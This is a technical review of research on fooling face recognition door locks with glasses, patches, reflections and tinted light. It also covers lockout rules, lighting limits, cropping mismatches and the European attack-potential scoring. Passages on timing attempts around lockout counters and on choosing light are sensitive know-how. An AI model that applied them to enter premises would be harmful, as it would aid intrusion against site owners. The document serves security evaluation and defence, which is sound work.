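*t* is a random combination of effects such as a tilt, a shift, blur or a change of brightness. At each step the program draws a batch of these combinations, averages the resulting scores and adjusts δ to raise the average. In an early version of this method, Sharif and colleagues took 30 to 50 photographs of each wearer in slightly different poses and looked for one pattern that worked on all of them. At every step they shifted the frame by up to three pixels and rotated it by up to four degrees.

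This kind of robustness takes many more queries to achieve. Cao and colleagues' search took an average of 76 queries when it had to satisfy a liveness check and a quality check on an unchanging picture, and 24,315 when it tried each candidate tint on 40 random views. The tints from the longer search fooled the liveness check in 87% of random views, compared with 53% for those from the shorter one. With random views, the four established methods found nothing. Cao and colleagues explain that these methods stop just across the boundary between "fake" and "live", where a slight rotation is enough to push the picture back to "fake".

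Simulated views leave out a good deal, especially the shape of the face. *Adversarial Camouflage* notes that flat stickers fit badly on a face, which is curved and changes shape. Its tests, which were of dodging, show unusually clearly how much weaker an attack can become when it is physically applied. A program first optimised patterns of stripes and chevrons as flat overlays. An image generator then drew the best ones onto photographs, and three painters applied a selection to 20 volunteers. With the most effective pattern, four networks averaged 29% accuracy on the overlays, and ten networks averaged 26% on the generated pictures. On the painted volunteers, the same ten averaged 80%, compared with 99.5% for bare faces and 95% for a random pattern.

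Imperfect painting cannot explain the whole gap. The volunteers' photographs were all taken on one day in even light, which makes two pictures of the same person easy to match, while the simulated tests used varied photographs of celebrities. Conditions at a door fall somewhere in between, because the camera is fixed but the enrolment pictures may be years old.

### Glasses, hats, masks and projectors

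Three of the researchers behind the 2016 eyeglass attack tested it by wearing the glasses in front of a camera. They had full knowledge of the two networks they attacked, one of which could recognize 10 people and the other 143. Each wearer tried to impersonate one randomly assigned target on each network. They kept neutral expressions and stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without outside windows. The paper describes these conditions as realistic for access control inside a building.

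| People the network knew | Wearer and target | Photographs named as the target | Same, with a minimum confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Man, 41, as Milla Jovovich | 88% | 48% |
| 10 | Woman, 24, as a male colleague | 88% | 75% |
| 10 | Man, 24, as Clive Owen | 16% | 0% |
| 143 | Man, 41, as John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 | Woman, 24, as Colin Powell | 16% | 0% |
| 143 | Man, 24, as Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

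The right-hand column is more relevant to a lock, because without a minimum confidence the network must give every picture a name from its list, however poor the fit. With a minimum, the average success rate over the six pairs falls from 68% to 54%, and two pairs fail completely. In tests on a computer, the frames had succeeded every time against both networks. Six pairs are too few to give a general rate, but they show that success varies greatly with who is impersonating whom. An attacker can check her own case at home before going to the door. Printing a frame cost about 22 cents. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2019), in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, later reported glasses that were more robust and less conspicuous.

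AdvHat, a 2020 attack, uses a printed sticker on a hat. Deb and colleagues note that it also assumed full knowledge of the network. A 2021 attack used printed patches of eye make-up. ImU, from 2023, used lipstick, and according to *Adversarial Camouflage* it needs photographs of both the attacker and the target, and a new search for each user. Kaznacheev and colleagues mention a fabric face mask with a printed pattern that lowered ArcFace's average similarity score by 0.554. That drop is large, since a score of 0.36 can be enough for a match, but this is again a dodging result.

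Of these older attacks, the most worrying for a door is probably AT3D, a 3D-printed, face-shaped textured mask from 2023. Its program adjusts the coefficients of a standard mathematical model of faces instead of colouring each point separately, so every candidate is a plausible face. *Adversarial Camouflage* says that this restriction helps the attack transfer to unknown networks, and that the masks can get past liveness checks as well as recognition. The attack requires specialised printing and a precise fit.

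An attacker can change a face's appearance with projected light, without fitting anything to the face. *Ghost Attack* (Fitzsimmons and Czajka, 2026) describes a 2020 attack that projected a pattern directly onto a face, and reports that it required access to the model and a separate calculation for each use. ProjAttacker, from 2025, projects the appearance of a three-dimensional mask. It does not require making a mask but, according to *Adversarial Camouflage*, depends on a dedicated projector and controlled lighting.

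### Physical attacks since 2025

Much of the recent work concerns dodging. Kaznacheev and colleagues filmed ten people wearing the forehead patch as they walked towards a camera and turned their heads by up to 15 degrees. ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of frames and FaceNet in 92% to 99%. The patch works mainly through its lower edge, just above the eyebrows, and trimming that edge almost eliminated the effect. Operators who suspect such patches can therefore ask people to uncover their foreheads.

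*From Pixels to Reality* (2026) shows the patch on a smartphone screen instead of printing it, which avoids the careful colour calibration that printing needs. It reports that this attack, which uses no knowledge of the target networks, dodges commercial recognition services and a real camera better than earlier attacks.

The results depend heavily on the network. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, the two FaceNet versions recognised only 49% and 55% of the pictures with the best face paint, while the largest conventional network and all three newer transformer networks recognised more than 90%. Face ID nonetheless failed to unlock several volunteers' phones. The paper suggests that a strict threshold may be the cause. If so, that threshold would make it easier to avoid recognition but harder to pass as somebody else.

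*Ghost Attack* does attempt impersonation, and with hardly any freedom at all. The attacker places an angled sheet of glass between her face and the camera, so that the camera sees her face through the glass and a reflection of the target's face from a tablet. The picture is a weighted sum,

$$I_{\text{captured}} = (1-R)\, I_{\text{attacker}} + R\, I_{\text{target}}$$

where *R*, the share of light that the glass reflects, was about 0.09. If the tablet is ten times as bright as the attacker's face, the two contribute almost equally. Beyond the choice of photograph, the relative brightness is the only thing to adjust, and the attack involves no calculation about the network.

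The paper's headline rate of 32.75% makes the results look much stronger than they are. Fitzsimmons and Czajka tested five networks at thresholds that should accept 5% of unaltered strangers. The networks matched the projected target in 0.5% to 9.3% of frames, so the reflection did at best about twice as well as no attack. The 32.75% is for ArcFace, and most of it consists of matches with someone who was neither the attacker nor the target. Such a match would be no use with a borrowed card, though it might open a door if the system compares each face with everyone enrolled.

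The effect is easier to see at thresholds meant to accept 1% of strangers, where three networks matched the target in 2.8%, 5.5% and 7.3% of frames and the other two never did. These figures pool weak and strong reflections, so the match rate is probably higher at the best setting. The risk is also higher than these per-frame rates if a camera keeps comparing frames until one matches. For the most vulnerable network, 27 of 100 videos contained at least one match with the target. Fitzsimmons and Czajka did not test the 1-in-10,000 setting that a door might use, and they suggest that a highly restrictive threshold might require different hardware.

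The claim that the reflection also defeats liveness checks has little support. The test used photographs on a laptop screen in place of a live attacker. A working liveness check should reject such photographs, but the three checks accepted 90% to 95% of them before any reflection was added. Two of the checks accepted fewer photographs with the reflection than without it.

### Must the attack be invisible?

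Kilany and Mahfouz treat invisibility to humans as part of what makes an image adversarial. Deb and colleagues dismiss glasses, hat stickers, projected light and make-up as unrealistic wherever a human operator is present, and they are right about a staffed border desk. *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models* (2025) likewise says that printed attacks inevitably leave conspicuous patterns, which has led some researchers to use infrared light or rapid flicker that people cannot see. At an unattended door, however, the attacker has no reason to accept invisibility as an extra restriction on Δ. Sharif and colleagues had a subtler reason for wanting invisibility, which is that someone wearing odd glasses can claim a misidentification was an accident, but that excuse is of little use to an intruder already inside the server room.

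Something does still inspect the picture at such a door, namely the software. To open the lock, a single captured picture *x* has to satisfy the liveness check, the quality check and the matcher together:

$$\text{PAD}(x) = \text{live}, \qquad Q(x) \ge q, \qquad S(f(x),\, y) \ge T$$

where *Q* is the quality score and *q* the minimum that the system accepts. An attacker can approach this from either end. If she comes in person with patterned glasses, she brings a live face, and has to spend her freedom on looking like the victim to the matcher. If she brings a photograph of the victim, the match is nearly automatic, and she can spend all her freedom on the liveness check. AdvColor takes the second route: the attacker holds up a printed portrait and shines a coloured lamp on it.

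Cao and colleagues' simulations show that an attack can beat one check every time and still usually fail overall. One of the established methods always fooled the liveness network, but its pictures were so distorted that its overall success rate was 1%. AdvColor had a milder form of this problem when its search ignored picture quality, beating the liveness check every time but succeeding overall in 29% of cases. Including quality in the search raised the overall rate to 94%, and AdvColor still beat the liveness check every time.

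For the physical test, Cao and colleagues used an iPhone to photograph printed portraits under a coloured light. The light and a tripod cost less than $38. The liveness network accepted 7% of the prints in ordinary light and 96% in the best arrangement with coloured light. They report an overall success rate of 88%, but define it as counting only pictures that passed the liveness and quality checks. Taken literally, this would mean that at most 84% of all attempts succeeded. Some tints worked on many portraits, so an attacker would not need a new search for each victim. The best of these had an overall rate of 87% with the camera facing the print squarely, but 42% with the camera 30 degrees to one side.

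Retraining the liveness network on tinted pictures helped only a little. The attack still succeeded 85% of the time, after more than 33,000 queries, and the network became less accurate on untinted pictures.

The researchers took the photographs with a phone and fed them to the software from a computer, so they did not test any of this at a door. During the search, their program had separate access to the liveness verdict and the quality score, whereas an attacker at a door would learn only whether it opened. The liveness network was trained on videos of only 50 people, and a commercial supplier would presumably use far more.

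Cao and colleagues also asked 40 people who said they worked in the industry which attacks worried them. About 78% considered visible or otherwise unrestricted attacks more harmful than faint noise, and 98% considered them easier to carry out. Half said customers had already reported problems with visible attacks. The researchers recruited them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and showed them descriptions and success rates for each attack, including the researchers' own. The answers are therefore weak evidence about which attacks are more dangerous, but the argument that an unattended door removes the need to hide doesn't depend on them.

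The best evidence on how much protection a real product adds comes from a smaller test. Cao and colleagues photographed prints lit in randomly chosen colours and submitted 500 of the photographs to two commercial liveness checks, which accepted 10.6% and 3.2% of them. They could not tune the colours to these products, so a determined attacker might do better. But they give no acceptance rate for the same prints in white light, so some of the photographs might have been accepted without the coloured light. Even at the 3.2% rate, an attacker would have about a 15% chance of at least one success in five tries, if the tries were independent and nothing else stopped her.

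Much of the resistance seems to have come from rules about the picture. The picture had to include the area around the face, which exposed the edges of the paper, and one of the products often rejected coloured light before its liveness network processed the face.

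## How do limits on time, brightness and noise affect the attack?

The commercial liveness product that often rejected coloured light was enforcing a limit on the pictures it would accept. A site can also limit how long someone may stand at the camera, how many times they may try and how noisy a picture may be. These limits protect the door only if something enforces them. A vendor might rate a terminal for light between 50 and 10,000 lux (the unit of illumination), but if the terminal still compares faces at 20 lux, an attacker can arrive when the corridor is dark. Many research studies also assume the attacker changes each pixel by at most 8 levels out of 255, but no door enforces that limit.

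### Attempts and lockouts

The former contractor can prepare at home for weeks on a terminal she has bought. An evaluator counts this preparation towards the effort of the attack, but the site controls only her time at the camera.

Repeated attempts follow the same formula as a search of many records. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then *n* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

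$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

| Chance per attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 39% | 63% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 92% | 99.4% |

At a door with a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, a stranger has a 0.01% chance of getting in on each attempt, and repeated attempts help her little. An attack with a 5% success rate will probably work at least once in 50 attempts.

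NIST's login guidelines require a wait of at least 30 seconds before each further attempt after five consecutive failures, or ten with adequate PAD. After 50 consecutive failures, or 100 with PAD, the system must disable biometric login. If each attempt takes ten seconds, an attacker could make 50 attempts in about 31 minutes and 100 in just over an hour, including the waits. A colleague would surely question an attacker who spent that long at a busy entrance, but she might well have enough time at a basement door at night. NIST describes these failure limits as upper bounds, and a door owner has good reason to set much lower ones.

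The larger allowance for systems with PAD seems hard to justify against a prepared attacker. Under the guidelines, tests should show that the system accepts fewer than 7% of presentation attacks. An attack that works just under 7% of the time would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

A limit that counts only consecutive failures can also miss attempts spread over many days. NIST recommends resetting the count whenever the user logs in successfully. Suppose the door follows the same rule and the contractor has copied an employee's card. She makes four attempts each night, and the employee resets the count each morning by coming to work. Over 250 working days, the contractor makes 1,000 attempts without triggering a delay. If each attempt has a 0.01% chance of success, she has a 9.5% chance of getting in, and at 1% per attempt she is almost certain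 to. To catch her, the owner would need a limit on total failures per card over a longer period, or an alert to the cardholder about failed attempts.

Without cards, the controller has no personal counter to increase after a failure, because a face that matches nobody isn't linked to an account. It can count failures at the door instead, but then any employee who walks through resets the count, and an attacker who keeps failing can lock everyone out. With cards, she can lock out one person by failing on purpose. NIST recognises this problem for logins and suggests delays that grow from 30 seconds to as much as an hour as the user approaches the limit on failed attempts.

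### Repeated attempts are rarely independent

The table's figures apply only if every attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier results. In practice, some attackers can impersonate a given target easily, while others can't do it at all and gain nothing by trying again. With Sharif and colleagues' patterned glasses, for example, two of the six pairings of attacker and target succeeded in every photograph and two in none.

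Let *P* be the chance per attempt for one particular attacker, target and door, and let *p* be its average over many such cases. If the attempts within each case are independent, the average chance of success within *n* attempts is

$$1 - \mathbb{E}\big[(1-P)^n\big] \;\le\; 1-(1-p)^n$$

The inequality holds because (1 − *P*)ⁿ is a convex function of *P*. The same 5% average can therefore give very different chances of success over repeated attempts. If every case has a 5% chance, the attacker succeeds 23% of the time within five attempts and 92% within fifty. If one case in ten has a 50% chance and the rest have none, the figures are 9.7% and 10%. If the attack always works in one case in twenty and never in the others, both figures are 5%.

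So the simple formula gives an upper limit as long as the attacker keeps doing the same thing, but not if she learns from her failures. If the terminal displays "too dark" or "move closer", she can tell which check she failed and fix the problem. She can also vary her attempts by bringing different prints, changing the angle or returning on another day.

Genuine users' failures are also correlated. If they were independent, a false non-match rate of 5% would produce five failures in a row about three times in ten million. But someone who fails five times probably has a swollen eye or a new beard that makes nearly every attempt fail. Among genuine users, a strict lockout mainly affects people like this.

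One attempt may contain many comparisons. At 30 frames per second, a camera takes 300 frames in ten seconds, and a system might open the door as soon as one of them matches. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so 300 frames help an attacker much less than 300 separate attempts would. In Fitzsimmons and Czajka's reflection attack, 27 of 100 videos contained a match for the most vulnerable network. If the frames had been independent and 7% of them matched, four or five frames per video would have been enough to reach that rate. An owner can block attacks that work only at an occasional angle by requiring several frames to match before the door opens. Most genuine users would hardly notice this rule, but it would do little against an attack that works in most frames.

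### A change of brightness is not a small perturbation

A simple model of brightness multiplies every pixel value by a gain *a*, adds an offset *b* and clips the result to the range that the image can hold:

$$p'_i = \min\big(255,\; \max(0,\; a\,p_i + b)\big)$$

More light or a longer exposure raises the gain, and stray light on the lens raises the offset. A gain of 1.2 raises a mid-grey value of 128 by about 26 levels to 153.6, which is more than three times the 8-level change allowed to an attacker in many studies.

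Face networks nevertheless cope well with brighter and darker pictures. *OODFace* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 networks on benchmark photographs with 20 kinds of damage, each at five strengths. Averaged over the five strengths, changes of brightness lowered ArcFace's accuracy only from 99.50% to 99.05%, while reduced contrast lowered it to 92.92%. Sharif and colleagues' simulated attackers needed to change pixels by an average of only 1.7 levels. Attackers can choose the direction of change separately for each pixel, whereas a change of brightness pushes every pixel the same way and resembles variation already present in the photographs on which networks train.

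A network's tolerance of changing light is no evidence that it resists small adversarial perturbations, or the reverse. Kang and colleagues tested ten models protected against adversarial noise, some by special training and others by transforming the image first. These defences produced only limited improvements on ordinary image damage.

The brightness model also shows what happens to the attacker's own pattern. If nothing is clipped, a picture with a perturbation δ becomes

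$$a(p+\delta)+b = (ap+b) + a\delta$$

The camera scales the perturbation along with the face. Halving the gain shrinks an 8-level pattern to 4 levels, and rounding to whole numbers then removes some of the remaining detail. At a gain of 1.2, every value above 212 becomes 255, so any pattern in the brightest parts of a patch disappears. Changing light can therefore defeat an attacker who prepared for only one brightness.

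### Attacks that allow for changing light

An attacker can prepare for a range of brightness levels. In *On Brightness Agnostic Adversarial Examples Against Face Recognition Systems*, Singh, Momiyama and colleagues (2021) randomly changed the picture's brightness while searching for a perturbation. They altered the whole picture, the patch and a randomly chosen rectangle by different amounts, since shadows and reflections make a face unevenly bright. They started with no change and widened the range as the attack improved, a technique known as curriculum learning. Without this gradual start, large changes in brightness keep shifting the direction of the search.

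The tests covered eyeglass patterns, stickers, and noise of at most 4 levels over the whole face. Each combination of pattern and network had 100 attacks, each tried under 100 random changes of brightness. The table gives the impersonation success rates, averaged over the four networks used to prepare the attacks. "Ordinary" means a standard search that ignored brightness.

| Perturbation | Ordinary, network known | Prepared for brightness, network known | Ordinary, network unknown | Prepared for brightness, network unknown |
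|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglass pattern | 38% | 55% | 13% | 15% |
| Sticker | 50% | 73% | 12% | 14% |
| Faint noise | 27% | 45% | 16% | 27% |

Preparing for changes in brightness clearly helps an attacker who has the network. For an attacker who doesn't, the gain with glasses and stickers is about two percentage points, too small to mean much with 100 attacks per case. The gain with faint noise was larger, but such noise is very hard to deliver through a door camera. The attacker's lack of knowledge about the network therefore protected it more than changing light did. The paper doesn't report the threshold behind these rates, so they can't be used to predict what would happen at a door with a strict threshold.

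Singh and colleagues also tested the eyeglass pattern physically, printing it at nine brightness levels and photographing the prints from various angles. They report a mean success rate 39.96% higher than the ordinary attack's, and 24.67% higher than that of an earlier method that allowed only for uniform changes in brightness. They give no absolute rates and do not say whether these figures are percentage points or relative gains. The experiment varied the brightness of the print, not the lighting in the room.

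*Robust Attacks on Deep Learning Face Recognition in the Physical World* (2020) tested FaceAdv, an attack that uses printed stickers, under room lighting of 30, 130 and 250 lux. FaceAdv estimates the illumination in advance so that the simulated stickers match the brightness of the face. Performance generally changed little, but the attack failed against ArcFace at 250 lux, so the average result is not a reliable guide to a particular network and light level. All three levels are typical of indoor lighting, and daylight outside can exceed 10,000 lux.

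Daylight did not weaken the forehead patch that Kaznacheev and colleagues tested. In their two sets of trials, its success against ArcFace was 2 and 5 percentage points higher outdoors than indoors. The wearers were trying to avoid being recognized, however, so the result may not hold for impersonation.

### The attacker can choose the light

The system has to work for staff at all hours, but an attacker who can study the site first can choose the time when her attack works best. If it succeeds 60% of the time in the hour around sunset and never otherwise, its average success rate over a day is 2.5%. That average understates the risk, because she will come at sunset.

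She can also bring her own light. Suppose her lamp delivers 100 lux to her face. It supplies about 17% of the light reaching her in a lobby lit at 500 lux, and 77% in a corridor at 30 lux. Bright, fixed lighting makes any lamp or projector less effective, and dimming the lights at night to save electricity makes it more effective.

Cao and colleagues searched in simulation for lamp colours that would work at between 0.2 and 1.8 times the original brightness, but their physical attack still depended on the positions of the lamp and camera. It worked best with the camera 60 cm from the print, because closer pictures had dazzling reflections and more distant ones were too dark. It also worked better with the lamp 30 or 60 degrees to one side than with it shining almost straight at the print. An attacker could find these positions with a few test photographs at home, but at the door she would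 have to reproduce them around a camera that she can't move.

*Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of ways to avoid recognition, describes an attack called ARA that searches for natural-looking lighting under which a network no longer recognises a face. ARA worked in a physical test with precise relighting hardware. The survey also describes an attack on cameras that measure the shape of a face by projecting stripes of light onto it. The attacker projects extra light that corrupts the measurement, and the attack works despite head movement. Both attacks help a person avoid recognition, so as described, neither would open an ordinary door, which requires a recognised face.

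The owner can enforce limits on light by using fixed lighting, shading the camera from the sun and rejecting pictures that are too dark, too bright or strongly tinted. Measuring and reporting the room's light level does not enforce a limit. A terminal that lights the face with its own near-infrared lamp depends less on the room's lighting.

### Random noise and adversarial noise

"Noise" here can mean two unrelated things. One is untargeted error in the image. Sensor noise is random error in each pixel value and is most visible in dim light. JPEG compression also adds error by discarding fine detail to make files smaller, and resizing adds error by merging neighbouring pixels. The other is adversarial noise, which is found by searching for changes that move the score in one direction.

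In the approximation from the previous section, an attacker who moves every value by ε gains about ε Σ |*gᵢ*|, where *gᵢ* is the rate at which the score changes with pixel value *i*. With random noise of standard deviation σ, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical change in the score is only

$$\sigma\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i g_i^2}$$

If all 37,632 values in ArcFace's input mattered equally, the attacker's noise would be about 194 (√37,632) times as effective as random noise of the same size. Random noise would lower the score half the time, and to match a perturbation of 8 levels it would need a standard deviation of more than 1,500 levels, on a scale that ends at 255.

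Random noise usually makes genuine pictures harder to recognise, so it is a poor way to impersonate anyone, although badly degraded pictures can make strangers look alike, as Grother warns of tiny images. The damage from noise depends greatly on which network the product contains. In Kang and colleagues' tests, Gaussian noise (random noise with a bell-shaped distribution) lowered ArcFace's accuracy to 93.21% and SphereFace's to 73.13%. JPEG compression left them at 98.92% and 95.44%.

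Compression and filtering can also weaken an attack. Singh and colleagues tested their attack against JPEG compression, a reduced number of brightness levels, and a median blur, which replaces each value with the middle value of its neighbours. They found insufficient evidence that their attack did better than the other attacks against these defences, so preparing an attack for one kind of change may not prepare it for another.

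### When the attacker crops the face differently

An attacker who prepares on a copy of the network may use different software from the target system to find, crop and resize the face. Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, measured the effect of such differences. They tested seven face detectors and four resizing methods on 3,000 photographs of 300 celebrities. The network was always ArcFace, and the attacker had full knowledge of it. The three attacks, LowKey, MIM and TIP-IM, were all used for dodging. LowKey and MIM could change each pixel by up to 8 levels, and TIP-IM by up to 12.

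When the attack and the system used the same detector, the attack succeeded almost 100% of the time. The table lists LowKey's success rates with four of the detectors.

| Detector used to prepare the attack | System uses MTCNN | System uses OpenCV | System uses Dlib | System uses RetinaFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | 100% | 66% | 96% | 99% |
| OpenCV | 94% | 100% | 97% | 92% |
| Dlib | 53% | 23% | 100% | 48% |
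| RetinaFace | 100% | 64% | 95% | 100% |

The lowest attack success rate in the full results was 22%, a fall of 78 percentage points, but the effect varied widely between detectors. MTCNN and RetinaFace crop faces similarly, so an attack prepared for one works on the other. Swapping the attacker's and the system's detectors can also change the success rate. An attack prepared with OpenCV succeeded 97% of the time against a system using Dlib, while one prepared with Dlib succeeded 23% of the time against a system using OpenCV. An owner therefore can't assume that an unusual detector will stop attacks.

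The resizing method made little difference, except in one case that the paper does not discuss. When Croft and colleagues prepared the MIM attack with the crudest method, which copies the nearest pixel, the altered pictures remained very similar to the originals whichever method the system used. The attack itself seems to have failed in this case, whereas in the others the perturbation still worked when the system used a different resizing method.

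Croft and colleagues then adapted the attacks by having the program switch between detectors and resizing methods during its search. Against a system using OpenCV, this raised LowKey's success from 66% to 90% and MIM's from 69% to 89%. The detectors came from the same software library as those in the tested systems, so the attacker started with a good list of candidates. This is a realistic assumption for products built from public components. Someone who owns the terminal may not need a list, because the cropping software is inside it.

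Even with the same detector, the perturbation can interfere with the attack by slightly shifting the box that the detector draws around the face, so that the network receives a different crop from the one the attacker prepared for. When Croft and colleagues included this effect, the similarity between the original and altered pictures rose from −0.58 to −0.30 for LowKey and from −0.16 to 0.00 for MIM. Both scores are still low enough to avoid a match at most thresholds, but an impersonator needs a high score and might fail if the attack weakened by a similar amount.

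These results all concern dodging with faint changes to image files, at thresholds that accepted 5% of strangers. The exact percentages therefore don't apply to access control at a door, but the results show that testing with the wrong cropping software can make a vulnerable network look resistant.

### What strict limits cost genuine users

An owner who rejected every picture that was slightly dark, noisy or tilted would stop many attacks but would also turn away many members of staff. Kang and colleagues submitted their damaged photographs to three commercial face recognition services and recorded how many each service refused to process, often because it found no face.

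| Damage | Refused by Aliyun | Refused by iFLYTEK | Refused by Tencent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Contrast | 35.0% | 17.9% | 4.6% |
| JPEG compression | 0.5% | 0.03% | 0.1% |
| Fog | 44.3% | 7.4% | 17.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 90.0% | 71.8% | 48.9% |
| Part of the face covered | 39.9% | 29.5% | 40.4% |

With Gaussian noise, Aliyun's service was correct on 99.17% of the samples it accepted, but on only 9.95% of all samples when refusals count as errors, because it refused most of them. A vendor who reported only the first figure would hide the fact that hardly anyone could use the system under that much noise. The simulated damage includes extreme cases, and a clean camera in a lit corridor should refuse far fewer people. Outdoor doors are more exposed, and Kang and colleagues mention people who can't get into their apartments in snowy weather.

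Staff can stay within strict limits more easily if the site controls the conditions. *Longitudinal Study of Facial Biometrics at the BEZ* (Schulz, Funk and colleagues, 2025) measured how much faces vary naturally when conditions hardly change. The BEZ is a biometric test centre on a German university campus, and BSI took part in the study. Over about two and a half years, participants returned to a photo studio with fixed lighting, a plain background and 13 cameras. The analysis covers 2,476 recordings of people with neutral expressions and no glasses.

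Camera position mattered most. Schulz and colleagues compared each frontal picture with pictures that other cameras took at the same moment. At 15 degrees in any direction, one commercial algorithm rejected at most 0.2% of genuine comparisons. At 45 degrees, it rejected 1.0% to 1.3% with the camera to the side and 7.3% with the camera above the face. With the camera 45 degrees below the face, it rejected 17.1%, mostly because it could not extract a template. A 15-degree limit would therefore cause few false rejections of people who face the camera. But if the terminal is mounted at one fixed height, very tall people and wheelchair users may be unable to meet the limit, even if they cooperate.

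Time mattered less. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same algorithm's scores were on average 0.009 below their starting point in the first year and 0.016 below it in the third, and they varied more from day to day than over the whole period. Scores from the open-source algorithms, which included ArcFace, fell more steeply than those from the commercial ones. The day-to-day variation gives an attacker a reason to return another day, since a later attempt may be more independent than an immediate retry.

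The most useful result for an owner is that good conditions left room for a higher threshold. The commercial algorithm refused no genuine frontal comparison at any threshold from 0.755 to about 0.92, and its only false matches were between identical twins. A site that could reproduce the studio conditions could use a higher threshold, which would make impersonation harder without refusing more of its staff. Schulz and colleagues consider 0.755 more realistic because everyday pictures are worse and more varied. They have also collected almost 33,000 recordings at automated border gates, where conditions are closer to those at a door, but this analysis doesn't include them.

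They recommend re-enrolling people from time to time as their faces change. If staff do this at a supervised desk, the site can keep its records current without the automatic template updates that Lovisotto and colleagues exploited.

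## How is the attacker's effort measured?

Evaluators usually measure an attacker's effort as attack potential, a score that adds up the time, skill, knowledge, equipment and access an attack needs. If a laboratory shows that printed glasses can open a door, the site owner also needs to know how hard the attack was, because one that took specialists a month is a different threat from one that anybody could copy in an afternoon. Attack potential comes from Common Criteria, an international framework, also published as ISO/IEC 15408, that laboratories use to evaluate the security of IT products.

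*Description of metrics for the evaluation of vulnerabilities to direct attacks* (Tekampe, Merle and colleagues, 2014) explains the basic method. An evaluator scores an attack on elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the product, "window of opportunity" and equipment, then adds the scores. To earn a given level of resistance, a product has to withstand every attack whose total falls in that level's range.

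They also explain why the share of fakes that a system catches can't replace this score. A system may recognise 99% of all fakes and still be fooled almost every time by one "golden fake" made in a particular way, and an attacker who has that fake has no reason to use any other.

Work on adapting attack potential to biometrics dates back to at least 2010, when Spain's National Cryptologic Centre and the Autonomous University of Madrid covered it in a supporting document on biometric devices for Common Criteria. ISO/IEC's *Criteria and methodology for security evaluation of biometric systems* (2020), the international standard usually cited as ISO/IEC 19989-1, has a binding annex on attack potential.

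### Finding an attack and repeating it

A single total for the attacker's effort doesn't separate the work of finding an attack from the work of using it. Someone may need months of research to discover that a certain pattern fools a certain terminal, but anyone who has the pattern can then use it in a minute. Smartcard evaluators met this problem first and split the score into these two phases, and Tekampe and colleagues proposed the same split for biometrics.

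Identification is the effort of creating the attack and showing that it works. For the former contractor, this means buying a terminal, finding a substitute for its network, calculating a pattern, printing it and testing it at home. This work produces a script, a set of instructions that somebody else could follow. Exploitation is the effort of carrying out the script on the real target, and the person who does this may be someone else with much less skill. For the contractor, it means putting on the glasses and standing at the door.

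Tekampe and colleagues count elapsed time only in the identification phase. Time at the target falls under the window of opportunity, which also covers guards and limits on attempts. They also use this factor to account for unreliable attacks, rating an attack "easy" to exploit if it needs one to three tries, "medium" if it needs five to ten, and "difficult" if it needs more than 50. An attack that works 2% of the time, and so needs about 50 tries on average, would count as much harder than one that works half the time.

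### The draft European scale

Tekampe and colleagues left the numbers for later work. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) gives a full set in *European requirements for biometric products*, a working draft it circulated for comment in March 2024. In each pair, the first number is for identification and the second is for exploitation.

| Factor | Points for identification / exploitation |
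|---|---|
| Working time | Under an hour 0/0; under a day 1/3; under 3 days 2/4; under 7 days 3/6; under 25 days 6/8; over 25 days 10/10 |
| Expertise | Layman 0/0; skilled 2/2; expert 5/4; multiple experts 7/6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0/0; restricted 2/2; sensitive 4/3; critical 6/5 |
| Equipment | Standard 0/0; specialised 2/4; bespoke 4/6; multiple bespoke 6/10 |
| Access to the product | Easy 0/0; moderate 2/2; difficult 4/4 |
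| Access to the victim's biometric | Not needed or easy 0/0; moderate 4/4; difficult 8/8 |
| Scrutiny during the attack | None 0/0; overseen 2/3 |

The factors "access to the product" and "scrutiny" cover much of what Tekampe and colleagues called "window of opportunity". Tekampe and colleagues, however, counted the effort of obtaining the victim's biometric as part of elapsed time. A short time scores higher in exploitation than in identification, presumably because the attacker runs more risk spending a day at someone else's door than at home. Equipment that the attacker has to bring along also scores higher in exploitation, presumably for the same reason.

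Information is "restricted" if the vendor shares it under a non-disclosure agreement, "sensitive" if only particular teams at the vendor have it, and "critical" if the vendor also keeps it in a highly secured environment. Access to the product during identification is "easy" if anyone can buy it at a reasonable price, and "moderate" if it is sold only through specialised channels. Access is also "moderate" if the laboratory switched off the limit on attempts in order to save time, because the points for that rating make up for help that a real attacker would not get.

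The evaluator adds both phases together and looks up the grade:

| Grade of the attack | Points in total | Highest AVA_VAN level the product meets |
|---|---|---|
| No rating | Below 10 | None |
| Basic | 10–19 | 1 |
| Enhanced Basic | 20–29 | 2 |
| Moderate/Substantial | 30–39 | 3 |
| High | 40 or more | 4 or 5 |

AVA_VAN is the Common Criteria's set of graded levels for vulnerability analysis. The evaluator may enter "not practical" for time, equipment or scrutiny, and one such entry places the whole attack outside the scale. CEN reserves this entry for attacks that only powerful organisations such as intelligence agencies could carry out, or for cases where a guard stands next to the attacker and checks thoroughly.

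None of this is settled for access control. The March 2024 draft's editors copied the scale from a sister project on injection attacks and planned to replace it with a reference once that project finished. CEN published the result in November 2024 as the technical specification CEN/TS 18099, *Biometric data injection attack detection*. Its rating chapter has the same seven factors in the same order. An April 2025 working draft for a future international standard, ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), gave the same weights and grades as the March 2024 draft, though it renamed identification "discovery". The published specification therefore probably kept the weights, but an auditor should copy them from the published text rather than a draft.

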